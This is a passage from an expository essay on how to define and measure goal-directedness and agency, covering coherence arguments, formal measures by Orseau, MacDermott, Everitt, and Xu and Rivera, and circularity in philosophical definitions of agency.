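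Suppose a man has no preference between an apple and a banana. He isn't indifferent either, because he still has no preference when a penny is added to the apple, even though he prefers an apple and a penny to an apple alone. No assignment of numbers to these options fits his preferences, because the banana would have to be worth the same as the apple with or without the penny. A trader could exploit him if he agreed to swap his apple and penny for a banana, and then the banana for an apple. He can prevent this by refusing any trade that would leave him with something worse than what he gave up earlier. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes a rule of this kind, under which a system avoids any action that, combined with its earlier actions, would produce a sure loss. Such a system does not need preferences over all possible states of the world.

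The man's rule depends on what he has previously given up. If utility may depend on histories, some utility function represents him, and the required theorem is true only because every system can be represented. If utility may depend only on fruit and money, the theorem would not be trivial, but the man is a counterexample to it. This disagreement is about logic, and it mostly goes away once both sides say what utility may depend on.

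People who think completeness is reasonable to require have asked critics for an example of a capable and useful system that lacks it. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* offers chess programs, which consider only legal moves. They play far better than any human and never try to hack out of the game or taunt an opponent, even though doing so might sometimes help them win. The example shows that great skill within a domain doesn't require preferences about everything outside it. It is weaker evidence about systems that must work in many domains at once, because the chess programs' designers restricted their options in advance.

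### Pressure towards coherence

Grace agrees that a coherent system could in principle behave in any way. But she objects that we want to know which behaviour is likely, and an incentive can change that without making any behaviour impossible. She sees three ways coherence might matter in practice: an incoherent system might reform itself, the process that produces it might make it more coherent, or more coherent rivals might outcompete it.

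These pressures act on a system's internal preferences, so a system can face them even when its behaviour fits some utility function. Grace imagines a creature called Alex that twitches on the ground. Its behaviour maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. But if Alex has other preferences, and the twitching comes from a conflict among them, it has a reason to change. If it has enough self-awareness and the means to correct itself, it will stop twitching.

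Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes she cannot attend, when she could have had unrestricted basic access for $5. The program is coherent if it simply likes agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards.

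Grace guesses that reform usually leaves a system close to where it started. A creature that is indifferent between one red ball and anything from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will also waste less effort, and so push harder towards whatever it wants. Grace compares the unreformed system to a company that rotates through three chief executives with different plans and wastes much of its effort reversing what the last one did. If she is right, reform tends to make systems more goal-directed in Shah's intuitive sense, and rarely turns them into twitching robots.

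Grace is careful about how much this establishes. A creature that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays faces no internal pressure to change, although its owner may want to change it after it pays $15 for a ball that the owner had refused at $13. Grace also doubts that an incoherent creature must want to reform by its own standards. The woman with the fruit sees every trade as an improvement, and it isn't obvious why she should give more weight to the three lost cents. Humans are also still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, as Grace illustrates with the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Together, these preferences violate the independence axiom.

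All of this assumes that what a system prefers is a fact separate from what it does. Richard Ngo, commenting on Grace's essay, argues that nobody has explained what this fact would be for a real system. He notes that Grace's own account of what should count as a preference, a tendency to produce certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, again defines preferences by behaviour. He compares expected utility to the health points of a game character, who dies when they reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are clearly related to health, but we would not know what it means for a real person to have 40 of them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such theorems would be a great advance if they told doctors how to prioritise patients. Ngo agreed, but said that a doctor who designed an artificial liver to maximise its health points would understand livers less well.

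Grace anticipates the worry. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, and the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second to drive off eventually. The example makes it plausible that internal conflict is real and has consequences. However, the parts in conflict are people, whose preferences we already know how to talk about. The example gives no way to decide which parts of a thermostat or a neural network count as preferences. Ngo's question therefore remains open, and no theorem or training run could answer it until someone specifies what would count as an answer.

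Grace and Shah disagree less than their titles suggest. Grace distinguished weakly having goals (having some drive towards something at least sometimes) from strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Shah accepted that coherence arguments help to explain the move from weak to strong goals, though he did not know how large the effect is. He considers the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all, poorly supported. For example, he doubts that the language model GPT-3 cares about things, and finds it plausible that a superintelligent expert system would not. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary that Grace wrote and Shah approved, takes the same position, that advanced AI does not have to be coherent or goal-directed but faces some pressure in that direction if it is minimally goal-directed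 to begin with.

*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) likewise calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and behaviour that seems goal-directed. None of these replies claims that the connection is logically necessary.

### Training on outcomes

When the dispute resumed in 2026, the defenders of coherence arguments relied mainly on an argument about training. They argued that Shah's objection misses how the original argument worked. Almost any training process that grades a system on later outcomes will penalise circular strategies, and natural selection does the same to animals, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. A system could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories in which it trades fruit in circles, but training would remove that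 preference.

Their opponents replied that this argument makes two claims, that outcomes are what the system cares about and that a highly capable system that cares about outcomes will act like an effective utility maximiser. They accept that training on outcomes can support the first claim, and some of them think that powerful AI systems probably will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But this is a prediction about what developers will do and what training will produce. It does not follow from the requirement that a system should do well by its own preferences, because those preferences might be about something other than outcomes. If "coherent" were instead defined as "effective at bringing about future outcomes", goal-directedness would follow, but the derivation would be partly circular because the definition already contains the conclusion.

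Suppose a class of teenagers plays a pretend stock market. They don't care how much pretend money they finish with, and they all want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers. They will leave many easy profits untaken without doing badly by their own standards. Defenders of coherence arguments answered that these players would soon run out of money, so players with coherent strategies would dominate the trading. That seems right, but only because the market selects for money. The teenagers could lose all their money and still get what they wanted.

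Both sides could accept all the mathematics and still disagree about how far training on outcomes shapes a system's preferences. Grading a system on its money at the end of each session would penalise the fruit cycle only if some trader offered every trade in the cycle during training. Otherwise, the cyclic preferences would lose the system no money and might survive. If a trader did offer the whole cycle, a system with a fixed ranking of fruit would do well, but so would a system with gaps in its preferences and a rule against trading down. We could not tell from their scores which of the two the training had produced.

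## What makes "this system pursues a goal" a claim that could be false?

Every policy maximises some utility function, so claiming only that a system pursues some goal rules nothing out. The usual repair is to require that the goal either predict the system's behaviour better than a rival description does, or come from a limited list drawn up before looking at the behaviour. $U_\pi$, which rewards a rock for doing exactly what the rock does, meets neither requirement. It predicts the rock's movements no better than the laws of mechanics used to write it, and nobody would have listed it in advance.

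### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues chose a mechanical rule as the rival explanation. They tested their formula in a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta), where the system moves one cell at a time in any of four directions.

A device in this world reacts only to what is in the cell in front of it (a wall, nothing, or one of the four colours) and which way it last moved. That makes 24 situations. A rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are $4^{24}$ possible rules, or about 280 trillion, but the probabilities can be calculated without going through them one by one. The first time the system meets a situation, the device description gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the system goes left, left gets a probability of 2/5 the next time that situation comes up. This rises to 1/2 and then 4/7 if the system keeps going left, so a system that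 always reacts in the same way soon becomes easy to predict.

An agent in this world has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. From each cell, it takes a best move towards that balloon with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other move with probability $\epsilon$. Since $\epsilon$ is unknown, Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1, and then over the four balloons with equal weight. Suppose a system makes the single best move towards the magenta balloon 20 times in a row. The magenta goal gives this path a probability of 1/21, so the agent description gives it at least 1/84. Choosing moves at random would produce the same path about once in a trillion attempts.

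The results below are negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| What the system does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
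| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

*How badly each description predicts six paths through the grid*

The trip to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by 6.85, or odds of about 940 to 1. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon also counts as agency, because that balloon is hard to reach by reacting to whatever is in front of the system. So the claim that a system pursues a goal can be false here, as it is for the system that runs in circles.

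Some of these verdicts depend heavily on the set-up. Orseau and colleagues say that "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes the wall-follower more simply than wanting to avoid walls does, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the formula could not select it. The system that changes its mind counts as an agent only because they allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without that allowance, the agent description scores 92.14 and loses. For the random path, the formula gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, although guessing each move with probability 1/4 would score 138.63 and beat both descriptions. The formula divides all the probability between the two descriptions, even when both are bad.

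Adding more goals to the list brings back a version of the original problem. Orseau and colleagues consider using every computable device, with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ for a description $\ell$ bits long. Any agent can then be described as a device whose program contains a planner and the agent's goal. This program is longer than the goal only by the fixed length of the planner, so the evidence for agency can never exceed that length, however long we watch. Giving less weight to devices that need more computing time avoids this limit, but may make everything look like an agent.

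The penalty for running time also matters for one of their best examples, the network in AlphaGo that proposes go moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short, so they think the network is a strong case for the intentional stance even though it only reacts. But a program that plays go by searching every possible continuation is also short, and it is a poor rival to the intentional description only because it would take far too long to run.

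### A mouse with one choice and a rock in a pipe

Kenton and colleagues object that this kind of comparison cannot work when there are very few possible behaviours, because a goal cannot compress a description that is already as short as it can be. For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right and always goes right. If the possible goals are "right is better" and "left is better", the device and agent descriptions in the formulas above give the same probability to any number of right turns, so the result stays at one half however long the mouse is observed.

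The objection is weaker when the mouse has something to respond to. Suppose the cheese is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the mouse finds it ten times out of ten on each side. The device description needs a separate estimate of the mouse's behavior for each side, and gives the record a probability of 1/121. The agent description uses one goal and one error rate for both sides, and gives it 1/21. The probability that the mouse is an agent is then 121/142, or 85%, and it rises with further trials.

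Their other objection concerns a rock that happens to block a pipe. If staying put is the only thing the rock can do, the goal description and the device description both predict it with certainty, so neither has an advantage. But if the modeller treats the rock's width as its output and allows a hundred possible widths, the goal of blocking the pipe predicts the exact width, while a device description starts by giving each width a one-in-a-hundred chance. The rock then counts as an agent unless the list of goals also includes blocking pipes of many other sizes.

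### Beating random guesses

MacDermott and colleagues use a weaker rival, a random guess, and so avoid the deadlock over the mouse with one choice. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, starts from a utility function $U$. For every expected utility that some policy can achieve, from the worst to the best, they take the most random policy that achieves exactly that much. These policies serve as models of systems that pursue $U$ with every degree of competence, and they assume as little as possible about anything else. The score of a policy $\pi$ is how much better the best of these models predicts it than a uniform guess does:

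$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{what the system observes}) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi'$ ranges over the models, $D$ over the system's decisions, and $n_D$ is the number of options in each decision.

Take a single choice between left and right, where right is worth +1 and left is worth −1. The models choose right with probability

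$$q = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is positive for a system that does better than chance, zero for a coin-tosser and negative for a system that does worse than chance. As $\beta$ varies, $q$ takes every value between 0 and 1. If the system goes right with probability $p$, the best model has $q = p$, and the score is

$$p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) + \ln 2$$

A system that always goes right scores $\ln 2$, or 0.693, and one that goes right 80% of the time scores 0.193, the same scores as the corresponding mice. A system that goes right half the time scores 0.

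The formula doesn't change if we swap $p$ and $1-p$, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.693, as the thermostat wired backwards did. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero leaves the score unchanged, and multiplying by −1 turns a preference for cheese into a preference for avoiding it. This is reasonable, because a mouse that misses the cheese every time is probably not missing it by accident. But we can then infer from the score only that the cheese matters to the mouse, not whether the mouse wants it.

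A weak rival is also easy to beat. For example, a turnstile that only turns right scores 0.693 for the goal "right is better", the same as a mouse that prefers the right. The choice of what utility may depend on almost entirely determines what gets excluded. The table shows each mouse's highest possible score under three such choices, when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side.

| The mouse goes | Cheese or no cheese | Direction moved | Direction and position of cheese |
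|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese, always | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Towards the cheese, 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Away from the cheese, always | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Right, always | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Either way, at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, every mouse that doesn't randomise gets the maximum, because utility can now reward each action in each situation, as $U_\pi$ does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and avoid it by measuring goal-directedness towards variables other than the system's own actions. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little.

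The maximum score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the number of options in each decision. Twenty two-way decisions can therefore score up to 13.9, and scores from different environments are not directly comparable. The paper also proves that if a system's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as highly for the intermediate variable as for the target. For example, if a mouse can affect whether it gets cheese only by going to the kitchen, it will score at least as highly for going to the kitchen as for getting the cheese. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system wants something for its own sake.

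MacDermott and colleagues used a small grid in which a system has to reach a goal square while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. They mixed random moves into an optimal policy, which scored 2.4 for the reward it was built to pursue when 10% of moves were random, and 0.20 when 50% were. When they trained a neural network to find whichever utility function over positions fitted best, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9. The likely reason for this large gap is that the models assign lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, whereas random moves are as frequent near a cliff as anywhere else.

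They then enlarged the goal from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score for the best-fitting utility function the network found hardly changed (34.3 for one square and 35.4 for four). The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. With one square, the fitted score was lower than the score for the true reward. A perfect search would have scored at least as high, but the network may miss the best function, so the method gives only a lower bound.

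### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the measure with modified versions of the mouse. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good. They argue that wandering at random is then indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that the definition makes any system goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

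The measure gives the opposite result. If no action affects utility, the only model left is the uniform guess, so every mouse scores 0 for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly reply that 0 is the highest score any behaviour can get in the empty grid, but it is also the lowest, and on the measure's scale it means no evidence of a goal. The real weakness, the reverse of the one they describe, is that the measure can miss a goal. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid is looking for cheese, but the measure cannot detect this if it considers only whether the mouse gets any.

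Their second example replaces the mouse with a stone that cannot move. They accept that the measure may already handle this case, and it does, because a system with one option scores $\ln 1 = 0$. The third example replaces the cheese with a black hole, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They say that whether the measure handles this case depends on how we formalise it, since the two directions might lead to different states with the same utility. But for a given utility function, only the utility of the states affects the score. If both directions have the same utility, the uniform guess is again the only model, and the mouse scores 0. It can score 0.693 only if utility also depends on the route, in which case a mouse that always goes left may simply like the left-hand route.

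Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within a certain time. If all the cheese in the grid is yellow, "cheese" and "something yellow" predict the same movements and get the same score. Adding a yellow sponge could separate those two, but there would always be other descriptions left to separate. The problem also arises in practice. In the cliff experiment, the measure gave a higher score to a narrower goal than to the one the policy was actually optimal for.

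Rajcic and Søgaard add a case with two mice that each see the other's decision and respond at the same moment. The causal graph then contains a loop, so the standard calculation no longer works. We can avoid the loop by letting each mouse respond to the other's previous move and treating one mouse's policy as part of the other's environment. But this ignores the possibility that the second mouse would change its policy if the first did. Accounting for that possibility makes the calculation grow exponentially.

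### Wanting to and being able to

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may be half-hearted, or it may have a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues give it 0.193 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a system uses:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{best performance within its abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

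If finding the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the mouse averages 0.6 and a random mouse averages 0. The mouse scores 0.6 if it could have found the cheese every time, and 1 if its sense of smell limits it to finding the cheese 80% of the time. A mouse with a perfect sense of smell that always avoids the cheese scores −1. The score is undefined (0/0) when no action makes a difference, as with the stone or the black hole.

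It is difficult to find out what a system can do separately from what it does. Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with simulated blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a model can measure each one any number of times, with an error of about 10% each time. In a separate test, they asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The simulated builder's towers show what the model could have achieved if it had fully used its ability to measure.

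They tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests they reflect something about the model and not just the task.

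The measure assumes that the separate tests bring out each model's full ability. If a model underperforms on those tests too, its estimated ability is too low and its score too high. If combining several skills is a separate skill, a model that lacks that skill will seem unmotivated. The measure also takes the goal from the prompt, so it can show that a model is not pursuing the goal it was given but cannot detect a goal that nobody suggested. Without that restriction the measure would be trivial, since every deterministic policy scores 1 for $U_\pi$ as long as some policy does better than random.

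### Looking for goals inside a system

Xu and Rivera define the goal-directedness of a policy as the probability of getting it by picking a reward function at random and solving for the best policy, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. In the two-room world, with rewards on the rooms, settling in A and settling in B each have a probability of 1/2 under the first method and 1/4 under the second, so both have a ratio of 2. "Always stay" and "always switch" have a ratio of 0. The measure is therefore not trivial, but it still gives the rock that settles on the ground a higher score than the guard who patrols.

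To favour simple goals, they also sample "sparse" reward functions, which give a reward in only a few states. They train a classifier to tell which method produced a policy, then use Bayes' rule to convert its output into a ratio instead of computing the ratio directly. In random environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in one state forever, which optimal policies did less often than random ones. The features they tried were not enough to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

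For language models, they studied internal activations instead of behaviour. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta language model, on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds of training apart from the models' activations, and could still do so, with some noise, for models trained on a different set of problems. It placed the ten-token models between the one-token and every-token models.

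The classifier may only be detecting how a model was trained, and sparse feedback on mathematics problems may have little to do with pursuing a goal. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback only as an analogue of sparse reward, and a test of their approach on a simulated taxi was inconclusive. They had expected policies that look ahead by search to seem more goal-directed than the simpler policies they started from, but the classifier rated the two about the same.

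Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals by probing a system's internals at all. They argue that different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese while representing it only as something yellow.

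This is weaker evidence than it seems. A network's weights determine everything it does, so they must contain the information about its task, and one could recover it by running the network on a few inputs. The experiment shows only that these classifiers, trained on at most 1,000 examples, could not find that information in the raw weights. Activations, which Xu and Rivera used, may be easier to read.

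*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. It first tests what a language model agent can do, because a consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. It then changes the environment in controlled ways and adds tasks with several goals. Changes that kept the difficulty the same had little effect on the agent, as one would expect if it was pursuing the goal and had not just memorised a routine. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals did affect it, which is evidence against that interpretation. The paper also uses probes to test whether the agent's activations contain information relevant to the goal before and after it reasons. Such information would support the behavioural evidence, but a system can represent where the cheese is without pursuing it, as Shah's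 twitching robot illustrates.

### Can simplicity find the right goal?

Each of these measures assumes something about which goals are possible and how a system that pursues one goes wrong.

| Measure | What the goal has to beat | Goals allowed | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A rule that reacts to the immediate situation | Four balloons | Equally frequent everywhere |
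| MacDermott and colleagues | A random guess | Any function of the chosen variables | Rarer when they cost more |
| Xu and Rivera | A random policy, or one for a dense reward | Random rewards, preferably sparse | Few or none |
| Everitt and colleagues | Random actions | The task in the prompt | Only those that separate tests predict |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that simplicity alone can't identify a person's goal if we allow all possible goals and all possible ways of pursuing them. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Even if we know the policy perfectly, every reward function fits it, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that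 policy.

Such a planner sounds contrived, so one might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and compare a sensible account of someone's preferences and biases with three degenerate ones:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces their policy.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
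- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any account that yields the policy must contain at least about as much information as the policy. The degenerate accounts contain little more than that, so they are close to the shortest possible. A sensible account also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which makes it longer, so simplicity favours the degenerate accounts.

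Even if we excluded those by hand, another problem would remain. If we take the sensible account, reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner treat rewards as penalties, we get the same policy from the opposite preferences. The reversal adds only a few bits, so simplicity barely distinguishes someone who is fairly good at getting what they want from someone who is fairly good at getting what they hate. The same symmetry is why the mouse that avoids cheese scores high, and we could give it a negative score only by choosing to prefer one of the two readings.

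These results depend on the programming language used to measure length. One could design a language in which the correct account is a single character, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that the results hold for any reasonable language. Simplicity can still help to decide whether a system has a goal, but only after we fix the planner, which is how the system turns goals into actions. The trivial goal $U_\pi$ then takes about as long to describe as the policy, so it explains nothing that the policy didn't, while a short goal that predicts a long list of actions does explain something. A 2023 definition by Vanessa Kosoy, which Xu and Rivera summarise, uses this idea by requiring a goal that is much simpler than any policy that achieves it as well as the system does. Finding such a goal means searching through every utility function and every universal computer.

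Watching the system in more environments doesn't remove this need, since the argument already assumes complete knowledge of its policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which observation alone cannot supply. People seem to share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Suppose a mouse goes left every time, wherever the cheese is. Someone who knows mice may say that it wants the cheese and has a blocked nose. A simpler explanation is that it likes going left. Its behavior in the grid could not show which explanation is right.

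## When does a definition of agency presuppose agency?

Someone who says that a mouse wants the cheese but has a blocked nose is assuming how a healthy mouse behaves. Definitions of agency can make similar assumptions, often through a word such as "autonomous", "choice" or "normal". We can test a definition for circularity by applying it to a doubtful case and checking whether any of its words must itself be defined in terms of "agent".

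### Autonomy

Suppose we define an agent as anything that can perceive and change its environment autonomously, and say that a system perceives autonomously if no outside agent has to help it. A language model that answers typed questions seems to fail this test, because it receives only the text that somebody gives it.

Suppose a small program on a timer does the typing instead, sending the model the latest weather report every hour. Under the definition, the model perceives autonomously if the timer is not an agent. But to decide whether the timer is an agent, we have to apply the definition of "agent", which refers again to the absence of outside agents.

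This circularity is easy to miss because the outside party is usually a person, and we already know that people are agents. The definition works only when we supply that knowledge ourselves, so it fails in the doubtful cases we wanted it for.

### Action, perception and goal

Barandiaran and colleagues object that the definitions of agency they collected from artificial intelligence and robotics leave sensing, acting and goals to intuition, and they say that a definition of agency shouldn't presuppose action. Russell and Norvig's textbook, for example, counts anything as an agent if we can view it as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. Pattie Maes requires a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals. Franklin and Graesser require a system that senses and acts "in pursuit of its own agenda".

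Whether such a definition is circular depends on how we define its terms. If acting is what agents do, the definition is circular. If acting is producing any output and perceiving is receiving any input, it is not circular, but a rock on a slope then perceives pushes and acts by rolling. "Tries" and "its own" are harder to define without circularity. A thermostat's agenda is arguably not its own because a person set the dial, but to explain why the person's agenda is her own, we seem to have to appeal to her being an agent. The word "aware" in Kenton and colleagues' causal definition raises the same difficulty.

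Cummins (2014) argues in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy* that Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of interactional asymmetry assumes the agency it should explain. The condition requires a system to be "capable of engaging in some modulations" of its coupling with the environment. Cummins argues that such verbs imply an actor, since a modulation needs a modulator.

Grammar alone can't settle this. The sun melts snow and a valve modulates the flow of water, and nobody concludes that either is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues also state the condition without any such verbs:

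$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions on their interaction. The equations for $S$ and $E$ are symmetrical, because the change in each state depends on both states. The equation for $p$ breaks the symmetry because, during some interval $T$, the system's own state changes one of the conditions. For example, a diver stands on solid ground until her muscles carry her off the edge of a cliff and into free fall.

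These equations don't refer to agents, but a boulder rolling towards the edge also satisfies them, since its own motion carries it over the edge. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this because they exclude the boulder with a separate condition, normativity. Cummins's objection would succeed only against someone who excluded the boulder by insisting that it doesn't really "engage in" anything.

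### Choice and preference

Economists have a well-developed way to avoid talking about minds. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. His main axiom is that she never reveals the opposite preference at another time.

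Suppose apples cost $1 and bananas $2 on Monday, and the shopper spends $10 on four apples and three bananas. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she spends $11 on five apples and one banana. Tuesday's basket would have cost $7 on Monday, and Monday's basket would have cost $11 on Tuesday. She could have afforded both baskets on both days, so she has violated the axiom.

If we define an agent as anything with preferences, and preferences as consistent patterns of choice, a ball rolling down a branching chute may qualify. The ball always takes the steepest open branch, so it appears to have a consistent preference for steepness. It is therefore an agent under this definition unless we deny that it chooses. The obvious reason to deny this is that a choice requires a chooser, someone who selects among options. But a chooser is already an agent, so the definition then presupposes agency.

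Economists already take shoppers to be agents, so they don't need a theory of choice that distinguishes agents from objects such as balls. But Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that Samuelson's revealed preference approach depends on the idea it was supposed to replace, that preferences are distinct from choices. We find Samuelson's consistency axiom plausible because we think choices express such preferences. If "preference" were just another word for choice, we would have no reason to expect a shopper's choices on Tuesday to be consistent with Monday's.

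Later critics added that choices also depend on beliefs. Daniel Hausman uses the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. An observer who knows she is alive and looks only at what Romeo does would conclude that he prefers death to a life with her. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to describe Romeo's options as Romeo sees them.

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend the behavioural approach, treating preferences as a summary of choices that implies nothing about what happens in anyone's head. In *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021), Johanna Thoma concedes that we need some facts about a person's mind to describe the options, but argues that preference itself can remain behavioural. Both defences may be good enough for economics, but neither helps to define agency, because Gul and Pesendorfer take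 the choosers as given, and Thoma needs to know what the chooser believes before any choice can be described as data.

### An abstraction for whom?

Many people who think that only physical things exist would say that an agent is an abstraction, a convenient way of describing many particles. The online forum question *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?* objects, "An abstraction for whom?" If an agent is anything that an interpreter finds it useful to describe in terms of beliefs and desires, we need to know what an interpreter is. Finding something useful requires having purposes, so an interpreter seems to be an agent.

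One respondent asks why the same problem doesn't arise for *The Odyssey*, which is also an abstraction, and the original questioner agrees that it does. But defining agents in terms of interpreters is circular because interpreters are themselves agents, whereas defining a poem in terms of its readers leaves the readers unexplained but isn't circular.

Barandiaran and colleagues find a similar regress when observers draw the boundaries. If a system is separate from its surroundings only because an observer separates them, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer to do the same for it, and so on without end. They conclude that an agent must draw its own boundary, and they cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who distinguished the identity that people give to an artefact from the identity that an organism has of its own. The regress supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that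 observers cannot supply every agent's boundary, though they might still supply the thermostat's.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives a different reason for not making goals depend on human interest. There are probably organisms that nobody will ever discover, and their goals interest nobody. A person can also care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal.

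We can avoid the circle by replacing the interpreter with a calculation. Another reply to the forum question proposes that an agent is something that performs a task better than any simple mechanism we can imagine. An amateur can tell that Garry Kasparov is good at chess because the amateur's own plans tend to do worse. This test depends on the amateur, but the reply suggests instead using the length of the shortest program that plays as well as Kasparov, with some allowance for its running time. Orseau and colleagues' formula similarly removes the interpreter, because it compares two probabilities that are the same whether or not anyone calculates them.

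Still, only an agent would ever use such a formula. Cummins emphasises the observer's role and argues that we recognise striving in a bacterium because we are living things that strive. This may explain how we came by the concept of agency, but it doesn't make the definition circular, just as a definition of "mammal" isn't circular merely because everyone who has applied it was a mammal.

### Reaching a goal under normal conditions

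The last example of circularity comes from a debate about purpose that began during the Second World War. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. The paper counts a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful. It excludes a clock, which moves towards no final condition, and a roulette wheel, whose designers wanted it to have no purpose.

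"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that the phrase "may be interpreted" in its definition of purposeful behavior is vague, but defends the idea by arguing that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. A person who lifts a glass of water to her mouth selects the purpose, not the individual muscle contractions. That seems right, but it explains purpose by pointing to something an agent does.

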